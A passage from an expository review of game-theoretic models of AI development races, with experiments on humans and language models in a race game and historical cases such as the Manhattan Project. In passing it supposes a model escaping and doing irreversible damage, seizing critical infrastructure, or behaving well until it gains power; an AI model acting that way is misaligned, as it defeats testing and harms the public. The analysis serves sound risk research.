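A laggard that gambles can make the leader less careful too. Because of the saviour premium, the leader may deploy a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched states are the most tempted to cut corners, but a racing state runs the same risk whether it leads or trails. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the risk depends on what a state has learned, so a laggard that deploys is more dangerous than a leader that deploys the same technology.

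### Racing for a prize with a negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI is likely to arrive sooner and be more dangerous. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it.

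Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. She said a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan reasons similarly about the suicide region, but here the danger depends on how much safety the firms give up, and therefore on how many firms there are.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues has a similar cutoff. Let W and L be 1, D be 9 and μ be 0.6, so that s is 3/n. With three teams, all take full precautions and the winner gains 1. With four, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the winner's expected payoff is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9, or −1.5. A team would still rather take part, because its expected payoff is about −2.6 if it stays and −3 if it drops out while the others carry on as before.

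That comparison assumes that the rivals don't change their behaviour. If the other three teams knew that one had left, they would take full precautions, and the team that left would expect −1, the loss from a safe defeat. Withdrawing visibly and credibly could therefore be worthwhile even when withdrawing secretly is not. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to slower, safer development, because its competitors respond by slowing down.

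In Gan's model, if one of several equally matched companies slows down a little, its rivals slow down only when the prize for winning is large enough compared with what a company keeps if it survives without winning. With three companies, the prize must be more than three times that amount. If it is smaller, the rivals speed up.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of them on safety, but make it more dangerous when the number is above that. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms.

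### Are more competitors more dangerous?

In Polborn's 2025 paper, by contrast, the most dangerous race has two players, and adding more makes them more careful, provided that no player values victory more highly than it fears catastrophe. In one example, players value victory a tenth as much as they fear catastrophe. If loosening restrictions by 10% raises a player's odds against a given rival by about a third, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players and 4.5% with five. If the same loosening multiplies those odds by about 17, the risks are 42% and 32%. These figures describe the safest equilibrium. There is always another in which every player abandons all restrictions, because that is a player's best response when everyone else does so.

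The models reach different conclusions because they are built on different assumptions about whose carelessness matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions affect the danger. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so its precautions are less likely to matter, but cutting them raises its chance of winning by as much as before. In Polborn's model, the loosest restrictions anywhere determine the danger for everyone. Loosening restrictions beyond everyone else's is as dangerous for a player with nine rivals as for a player with one, but it improves the player's chance of winning by less.

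| Model | Assumption that drives the result | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner's system can cause a disaster | More danger |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety | More danger |
| Polborn | The least restricted system sets the risk for all | Less danger beyond two |
| Gan | Every company's system adds to the risk | More danger in the cases calculated |

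Gan shows that whether companies race harder as others join depends on how risk is counted. If total risk at a given pace is the same for any number of companies, each company bears less of the risk it creates as others join, so it races harder. Total risk is then 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. If each company instead adds a fixed risk, companies may slow down as others join, as Polborn's players do. Total risk still rises in Gan's examples with up to five companies, because more systems can fail.

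For AI, the right assumption about whose safety matters depends on the type of accident. If the first superintelligence would prevent all later ones, only the winner's safety matters. If any developer's model could escape and do irreversible damage, the least careful developer's safety matters most, even if that developer is losing the race.

### Whose belief matters

In Polborn's model, all players choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear catastrophe much more than others. A player that is stricter than the loosest one can relax its restrictions to match without adding danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning. The common level therefore depends only on the player that values victory most relative to avoiding catastrophe, so persuading the other players that a disaster would be terrible does not change it.

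A careful developer's beliefs have more influence if only the winner can cause a disaster, because the developer's precautions then protect everyone whenever it wins. Outsiders such as governments or cloud providers might therefore want to help it win. Jensen and colleagues test this idea by giving one of two developers cheaper computing power. Helping the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve makes disaster less likely if the two disagree strongly, but can make it more likely if they disagree only slightly. The result also does not hold if each developer's system carries an independent risk.

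The advice often changes if the developers agree about how hard safety is to achieve but disagree about how bad a disaster would be. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues examine, helping the less worried developer is then safer. A lead relieves the pressure that makes that developer cut corners, while its more worried rival gives up less safety even when it is behind.

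## Deciding when to wait and when to move

A developer that waits gives up speed in exchange for whatever safety researchers learn in the meantime. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast safety research advances and whether the developer can learn by watching a rival go first.

### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, prompted by Amodei's call for pacing, models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face a chance of disaster per unit of time, which can grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently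 ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a racing firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and a racing rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, keeping level with the safety threshold, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β) without any risk.

Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. A profit that grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x) times its current level, and a constant hazard h lowers its value just as a higher discount rate would. For two firms that start level with the threshold, the payoffs are:

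- if both pace, 1/[r − g(α − β)]
- if both race, 1/[r − (α − β) + h]

Joint pacing is at least as good as racing when h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The left side is the danger pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth it gives up. The real hazard may rise during a race, so h is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the real one does.

Both firms can prefer joint pacing even though neither would pace while the other races. A leader that slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. The leader gains from slowing only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

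For example, suppose α is 0.3 a year, β is 0.2, r is 0.15 and g is 0.5. The payoffs below are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit. The last column assumes the leader is too far ahead for its rival to catch up.

| Effective hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

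In this example, the paper's exact hazard cutoffs are 5% and 15% for strategies that depend only on current levels of capability and safety. Below 5%, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps tied firms pacing along the threshold forever. From 5% to 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above 15%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not. Firms do better pacing together than racing together once the hazard passes the lower cutoff, but they can remain stuck in a race until it passes the upper one. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it is widest when each firm's progress does the most damage to the other.

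The companion paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from January 2026 that fits the middle range. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Executives risk little by making such statements, so the exchange is weak evidence of what either company would do.

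The upper cutoff is also limited in scope, because it comes from the choice facing a leader, whose speed determines how far the frontier gets ahead of safety. A firm that is level with a racing rival, or behind it, cannot lower the risk by slowing down, because the rival sets the frontier. At a hazard of 20%, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did, but a firm that was behind would still have no reason to.

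### When it is too late to pause

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm's strategy depends on its position relative to its rival and to the threshold. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little beyond the threshold, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Tied firms race when they are below the threshold, pace when they reach it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If they are far above it, they race forever.

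Firms give up on pausing because the systems they have already built would remain hazardous for the whole wait while their profits stood still. With a constant hazard of 10% and the other numbers above, tied firms pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. If g were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the limit would be 1.3 years. At that speed, safety advances about as far in 1.3 years as a racing firm does in three months, so a fairly small overshoot would be enough to make the firms give up on pausing.

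When pacing beats racing, firms can also sustain it by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. This requires each firm to see what the other is doing, which is harder when capabilities are hidden. Cooperation is not always safe, either. At a 10% hazard in the example, both firms could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. They would accept the danger because they would lose only their profits in a disaster.

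### "Dangerous now" and "slow to fix"

"Alignment is hard" can mean that the hazard is high or that safety progress (g) is slow. In this model, a higher hazard makes racing less attractive, but slower safety progress makes pacing less attractive because firms that pace have to move more slowly. Throughout the table, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, so α − β is 0.1.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Joint pacing beats joint racing from | Racing stops being an equilibrium above |
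|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 6% |

At an effective hazard of 7% a year, only racing is an equilibrium when g is 0.2, both racing and pacing are when g is 0.5, and only pacing is when g is 0.8. Firms can therefore switch from pacing to racing because they have become more pessimistic. Suppose two firms are pacing with a hazard of 6% and a g of 0.5. New research then convinces them the hazard is 7% and g is only 0.2. They now think alignment is harder in both senses, and they race because pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

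Slow safety progress also makes racing more dangerous, because the gap between the frontier and the threshold widens faster. The paper proves that the lost growth matters at least as much as this extra danger, but only if the hazard rises at a constant or decreasing rate as the gap widens. If the hazard accelerated, for example because systems beyond a certain level could improve themselves, slow safety progress could favour pacing. The conclusion that slow safety progress favours racing is therefore less certain than the conclusion that high current danger favours pacing.

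Fast safety progress doesn't guarantee pacing. If the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm's capabilities, because the gap opens so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up. Patient firms are more likely to pace in this case, since they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race.

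*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how differently the two kinds of difficulty affect the time a developer needs. The scenario covers roughly the same period as Gan's model of three competing companies, and at full speed that period lasts 18 months. A regulator limits the hazard to about 1% a month and allows at most 12 months of delay, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The developer therefore has at most 30 months.

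Without any new safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. If all the developer's computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If the final system were twice as dangerous, one more halving would bring the total to about 20 months. If safety research were instead half as productive, the work would take about 34 months, longer than the regulator allows. The developer would then have to exceed the limit or risk losing its lead.

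These are minimum times, because a developer also needs computing power to build the system. Gan fits the figures to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. But the contrast doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because when each halving of the danger takes a fixed time, doubling the initial danger adds one more halving, while making research half as productive doubles the time every halving takes.

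### Waiting first and racing later

The order of work matters as well as the total delay. Gan studies a plan in which a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. The plan works because the developer's computing power keeps growing. Suppose the original path would have used half of that power. If computing power quadruples in a year and research speed depends only on the amount used, a developer that starts a year late can follow the same path with one eighth of its power, leaving the rest for safety.

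In one version of the plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough to keep the plan within both limits. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan with the smallest loss for customers includes seven and a half months of learning, and they lose about 4%. A developer with a secure lead of a year would have time for either plan, but the model leaves out the possibility that the rival speeds up in response.

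Gan also separates the danger of running a system from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause stops the danger from building but not the danger from running existing systems. Moving more slowly through the same stages prolongs the danger from running systems without reducing the danger from building stronger ones. Someone who thinks today's systems are the main danger should therefore value a pause less than someone who fears the next generation, unless the pause produces useful safety research.

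*Racing to Ruin* considers the case where all the danger comes from building stronger systems. Two firms advance until they stop for good, and once both have stopped, they keep their profits without further risk. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than when the hazard equals the rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it advanced while its rival stood still. With α at 0.3, this hazard is 30% a year, the same as the upper cutoff in the pacing model when safety makes no progress. In one example, doubling the hazard at every level of technology halves the furthest point either firm can reach. High danger again favours restraint, here even though nobody is making the technology safer.

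If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, each would rather stop second, because a firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that when this delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

### Flaws that developers share

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a related problem, in which two firms with finished systems can each deploy now or spend one period testing first. Each system is unsafe with probability q. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and two active firms split the market. An unsafe system causes an accident in the period when it is deployed. The firm then pays a liability cost and can withdraw the system without further harm. A firm that deploys a safe system early keeps more than half of the market if its rival arrives later.

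Suppose testing is perfect, the liability cost is 1, q is 55% and an early firm keeps 90% of the market. Deploying now has an average payoff of 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10, in the first period. Since a test would reveal everything that deployment could, the firms' combined payoff is highest if both wait. But a firm that deploys first gains an extra 40% of the market in the second period if both systems turn out to be safe.

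If the risks are independent, both systems are safe 20% of the time, so the advantage of going first is worth 0.08. This is less than the loss of 0.10, so a firm waits if its rival waits. If the rival deploys, the two firms share the market and the first-period loss, which falls to 0.05 each, and deploying becomes worthwhile. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both firms wait and a bad one where both deploy, which Choi and colleagues attribute to "fear of missing out".

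If any flaw in one system is certain to be in the other, both are safe 45% of the time, and going first is worth 0.18. Each firm then deploys regardless of what the other does, though each would earn 0.05 more if both waited. The game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma at a correlation of only about 0.19. Correlation has this effect because it makes a firm with a safe system more likely to face a rival that also has one, so an early hold on the market is worth more. If the risks are independent, the rival's system is more likely to fail and leave the market to the firm with the safe system anyway.

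Shared flaws therefore strengthen the commercial reason to go first, even though they weaken the saviour premium.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly in one set of test results, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Wrong answers to test questions are only a rough guide to dangerous behaviour. But if safety failures follow the same pattern, leading developers' models share more flaws than their separate brands suggest, and may share even more as they improve.

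### Waiting to learn from a rival

When tests are unreliable, shared flaws can give a firm a reason to wait. If its system and a rival's are either both safe or both unsafe, the rival's deployment is a perfect test of the firm's own system. The firm can let the rival take the risk, then deploy only if all goes well.

The following payoffs are for the case where the systems share all their flaws, q is 60% and the liability cost is 1. They cover both periods, weighted equally.

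| Share an early firm keeps | Unsafe systems caught by tests | Both deploy | Deploys alone | Waits while rival deploys | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

In the top row, deploying first brings little lasting advantage, so each firm does better by waiting, no matter what the other does. Neither deploys, and each gets 0.07, though each would get 0.10 if both deployed. Raising the early firm's share to 90% makes deploying the best choice in every case. If tests also improve until they catch 95% of unsafe systems, both firms would prefer to wait, but fear of missing out can still lead both to deploy.

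In this model, firms therefore deploy prematurely only when going first brings a lasting reward and tests are good enough to make waiting worthwhile. A firm waits for its rival to deploy first only when tests are poor, the reward for going first is small, and the firms share the same flaws. If those flaws are only partly correlated, a firm may learn more from its own test than from its rival's experience. It then gains nothing by waiting for the rival, and the rival's early deployment makes it more eager to deploy too.

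Choi and colleagues also vary the risk while keeping the liability cost equal to the profit from a safe system. At lower risks, competition can make firms deploy too early. At higher risks, it can make them deploy too late to maximize their combined profits, because each hopes to learn from the other. Higher correlation generally makes whichever problem exists more likely. When q is above about 73%, neither firm deploys in the first period, whether they compete or coordinate. If an accident would do enormous damage to society and both periods matter equally, it is better for society overall if neither firm deploys before testing, even if waiting lowers their combined profits.

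A firm that waits can also learn from a rival's failure only if it survives that failure. In the model, the firm that deploys an unsafe system bears the whole loss from an accident, and a firm that waited loses nothing. Suppose instead that the other firm also loses some fraction of what the responsible firm loses. In the top row of the table, a firm whose rival deploys would then do better by waiting only if the fraction were below one fifth. If both firms lost equally, deploying would be better by 0.24, however large the loss. The shared loss cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model, and the firm that waited learns that the system was unsafe only after suffering the loss, too late to benefit.

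The value of watching a rival therefore depends on the kind of failure a developer fears. If a rival's customer-service agent leaks private data, a developer with a similar product can repair or withdraw it before launch, but doing so would not help if the rival's system had already taken control of critical infrastructure. A successful launch may also reveal less than is assumed in the model, where one period of use shows for certain whether a system is safe. A system that behaves well only until it gains more power or opportunities would pass that test, and a developer that had waited for the result would then be more confident in deploying a system with the same flaw.

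## Checking the predictions against experiments and past races

In the models so far, competitors compare their payoffs and choose the better option. Real competitors may instead copy their rivals, take chances when they fall behind, or give little attention to a risk they know about. Two experiments from 2026 show how people and language models behave in a simple race, and three twentieth-century cases show how scientists and governments acted when the dangers were real.

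### A race between pairs of people

In the July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online raced in pairs, each acting as a company. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round.

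| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player with the most steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. Unsafe play put the winner, but not the loser, at risk of a setback at the end that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

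Separate groups played with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. If players had to stick to one option, their average earnings over nine rounds would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Both safe; both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Both safe; both unsafe |

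Only unsafe play is stable below a maximum risk of about 52%, and only safe play is stable above about 92%. Between these limits both are stable, as in a stag hunt. The two higher-risk groups, at 60% and 90%, were both in this range. At 60%, a player should play unsafe if the rival is more than 32% likely to do so, but at 90% that threshold rises to 97%. On this reasoning, players should have been much more careful at 90%.

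Unsafe choices made up 64% of the total when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered the comparison between 60% and 90%, and found no difference. They also used a paid lottery before the race to measure each participant's willingness to take risks, but this measure did not predict who made unsafe choices.

The drop from 64% to 56% is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other differences, the effect of the risk level was too small to distinguish from chance.

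Unsafe play is common at 90% partly because a very small lead wins the whole prize. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player can play unsafe once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, this carries only a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%, and it earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. Always playing safe is therefore not stable at any of the three risk levels once players can vary their choices. Of the four strategies the study compares, the stable one at 90% is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Two players using this strategy would never play unsafe, so the participants were still far from the equilibrium.

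### What predicted unsafe play

Participants seem to have paid more attention to each other than to the risk. In one of the study's regressions, the odds that a player made an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The association with the rival's last move is weaker in another of the study's models, which lets the overall level of unsafe play differ between pairs. In that model, the estimate for a player who has just played safe is less than half as large and only borderline significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs. The researchers also warn that both players' moves depend on the whole history of the race, so the regressions cannot show that one move caused the next.

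The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant at the usual threshold, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. After a round in which the player had chosen unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders took slightly more risks. The experiment therefore only modestly supports Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a laggard with a real chance of winning will gamble.

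The researchers did not plan the analyses of race position and the rival's conduct in advance. A new experiment would have to confirm both findings before anyone relied on them, and the finding about race position needs confirmation more.

### A setback that only the winner suffers

In this game a player can escape the risk by losing, but an AI disaster of the kind that D represents would harm the loser too. Suppose instead that a setback wiped out both players' earnings, and that two unsafe players who tied faced one common risk, p. Against an unsafe rival, safe play would then earn 5.4 × (1 − p) and unsafe play would earn 68 × (1 − p). The risk reduces both amounts by the same proportion (the cancellation effect again), so unsafe play would earn more at any risk below 100%, instead of only at risks below 92%.

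The lower limit would stay at 52%, because when only one player is unsafe, that player always wins and so always faces the risk. Both players being safe would be stable in the same cases as before, but both being unsafe would be stable in more cases.

The experiment is therefore a better guide to a company that risks its own money or reputation than to one that risks a catastrophe for everybody. Participants were also strangers playing for a few pounds. The instructions gave the exact risk, so participants had no reason to disagree about how dangerous the technology was or to think themselves more careful than their rivals. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that a large increase in risk may change people's behaviour less than the payoffs imply, even when they know the risk precisely and would bear it themselves.

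### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Each model played against copies of itself, which gave 60 individual histories per model to compare with the human ones. The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each population to see which facts about the race best predicted its unsafe choices after the first round.

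| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 | Strongest predictor of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No clear predictor |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
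| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

For the human players, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight, while the gap between the players accounted for only 14%. This is another reason to doubt that falling behind was the main influence.

The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini-3-Flash always played unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 54% of the time at 90%. GPT-5-nano played unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the calculation for fixed strategies. It played unsafe in nearly every round at low risk, where only unsafe play is stable, and almost never at high risk.

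Players can reach similar averages in different ways. GPT-5.4-nano's 54% is almost the same as the human figure, but Pham and colleagues could barely predict its choices from the state of the race. They also sorted the histories into eleven common patterns. The humans showed all eleven, while most models showed only a few. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's histories fell into three mostly safe patterns.

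When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the models' unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human participants' measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference to their play. A personality described in a prompt acts as an instruction, so the models' results are not evidence about how an executive's temperament would affect a company.

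It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected earnings only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do much better, but nobody gave them this test.

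A further trial with three to five players gives little evidence on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

### Three past cases

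Competitors in a real race aren't told the payoffs. For each past case, it helps to ask what the competitors believed about the hazard and about their rivals, what they could check, and what they did.

| | Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard | Physicists feared igniting the atmosphere, then calculated that a bomb could not do it | Accidents could kill staff and people living nearby | Leading biologists shared a worry that nobody could quantify |
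| The rival | Germany might be ahead | The United States might be cheating too | Other laboratories would probably hold back |
| What they could check | Little about Germany until late 1944 | Little until 1991 | Published work |
| What they did | Built, tested and used the bomb | Expanded in secret | Put off two kinds of experiment |

### The atomic bomb

Writers on AI races often use the atomic bomb as an example of competition overriding fear of catastrophe. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans and destroy life on Earth. Stafford and colleagues write that physicists stayed worried until the first test, in July 1945, and that the work went ahead partly because of fear of a German bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that the United States continued despite Teller's fears.

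At first, some of the Manhattan Project's leaders took the danger of igniting the atmosphere very seriously. Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago laboratory, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he had thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Buck also reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. If that was his threshold, he considered the disaster more than 300,000 times as bad as getting the bomb was good.

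Compton's reasoning depends on what would have happened if the Americans had stopped. Physics determined whether the reaction could happen, so a German bomb of the same kind would have carried the same risk. Stopping would have protected the world only if the Germans had also failed or held back. Otherwise the cancellation effect would have applied.

But the physicists soon came to think there was almost no danger. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible" (quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*). Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin argued in a 1946 report that heated air would lose energy by radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

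Some unease remained. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, wrote that the flash of the first test was so long and bright that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility people had been joking about minutes earlier. The 1946 report ended by calling further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller himself wrote in October 1945 that the first test had involved longer extrapolations from known facts than later work did. Because the report dates from after the test, it is an imperfect guide to what the physicists had worked out beforehand.

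Even so, the people who approved the test believed it was very unlikely to end the world. Three years of work had reduced their estimate of q nearly to zero, a level at which the simple models predict deployment with or without a rival. The case is therefore poor evidence that competition makes people gamble with humanity's survival. It better supports the idea that people can become less cautious about a feared hazard once a calculation persuades them that it is unlikely, even if the calculation is imperfect.

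Fear of Germany explains much more about why the Manhattan Project began, and that fear was reasonable. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and Germany had started uranium research two years before the Americans, according to HistoryNet, a history magazine's website. Germany had also quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for a reactor, after Allied attacks.

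The Allies remained alarmed about a German bomb, and kept racing to build their own first, for almost two years after Germany had largely dropped out. According to the Nuclear Museum's online history of the Manhattan Project, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built up an industrial programme. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos to find out how far they had got. The museum reports that two physicists in Italy told the mission a German bomb would probably take at least a decade. But the mission reached a firm conclusion only in November 1944, after it had captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

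This uncertainty kept Joseph Rotblat from leaving. He had come to doubt that the Germans would succeed, but he could not be sure that they would not find a shortcut, as he explained in a passage quoted in the biographical work *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, and he lists the reasons they gave in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used. He had heard Groves say in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

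If fear of Germany had been the only reason for the Manhattan Project, work should have slowed after November 1944, when Allied investigators found evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb, or at least after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Instead, the United States tested a bomb in July and dropped one on Hiroshima in August. No enemy was close to having a bomb by then, so the United States was not trying to deploy before a rival could. A rival can give people a reason to start a project, but they may have found other reasons to continue by the time that one disappears.

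Rotblat's departure could not influence many of his colleagues, because the intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. They learned only that he was worried about his wife in Poland. One person's decision to stop is useful evidence to others only if they know the reason for it.

Albert Einstein signed a 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to act, and later regretted it. He told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted by Silver in the online magazine 19FortyFive). Einstein did not work on the bomb, so his regret concerns the decision to begin. He and Rotblat agree on that decision, and both trace their mistake to a belief about the rival rather than the hazard.

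Emery-Xu and colleagues also see the Manhattan Project as an example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear whether extra effort would bring victory closer, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily in secret. This fits their model, in which competitors are less cautious when a race is more decisive. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which would have encouraged secrecy and spending even if the physics had stayed uncertain.

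Historians know less about what Germany believed. Wellerstein (2013) found hardly anything published on the question when he wrote *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* He points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb does not show that it was unaware of the Allied project. German officials may have received information about the project but not believed it, or not passed it on. It is therefore hard to say whether better information about the Allies would have made Germany give up sooner or try harder.

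### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a case where only one side held back. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme soon afterwards, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

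Soviet scientists knew their work on biological weapons was dangerous. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times. In the worst known accident, in April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

Tan predicts that a warning shot of this kind will not slow a race, and the Soviet programme did continue to grow. But the accident is a weak test of his argument. Its damage was local, so there was no shared catastrophe to cancel out, and the cover-up prevented both countries from openly drawing the same lesson. The case shows that a government can carry on after a deadly accident it manages to hide, but it provides little evidence of how rivals would respond to one that everyone could see and understand.

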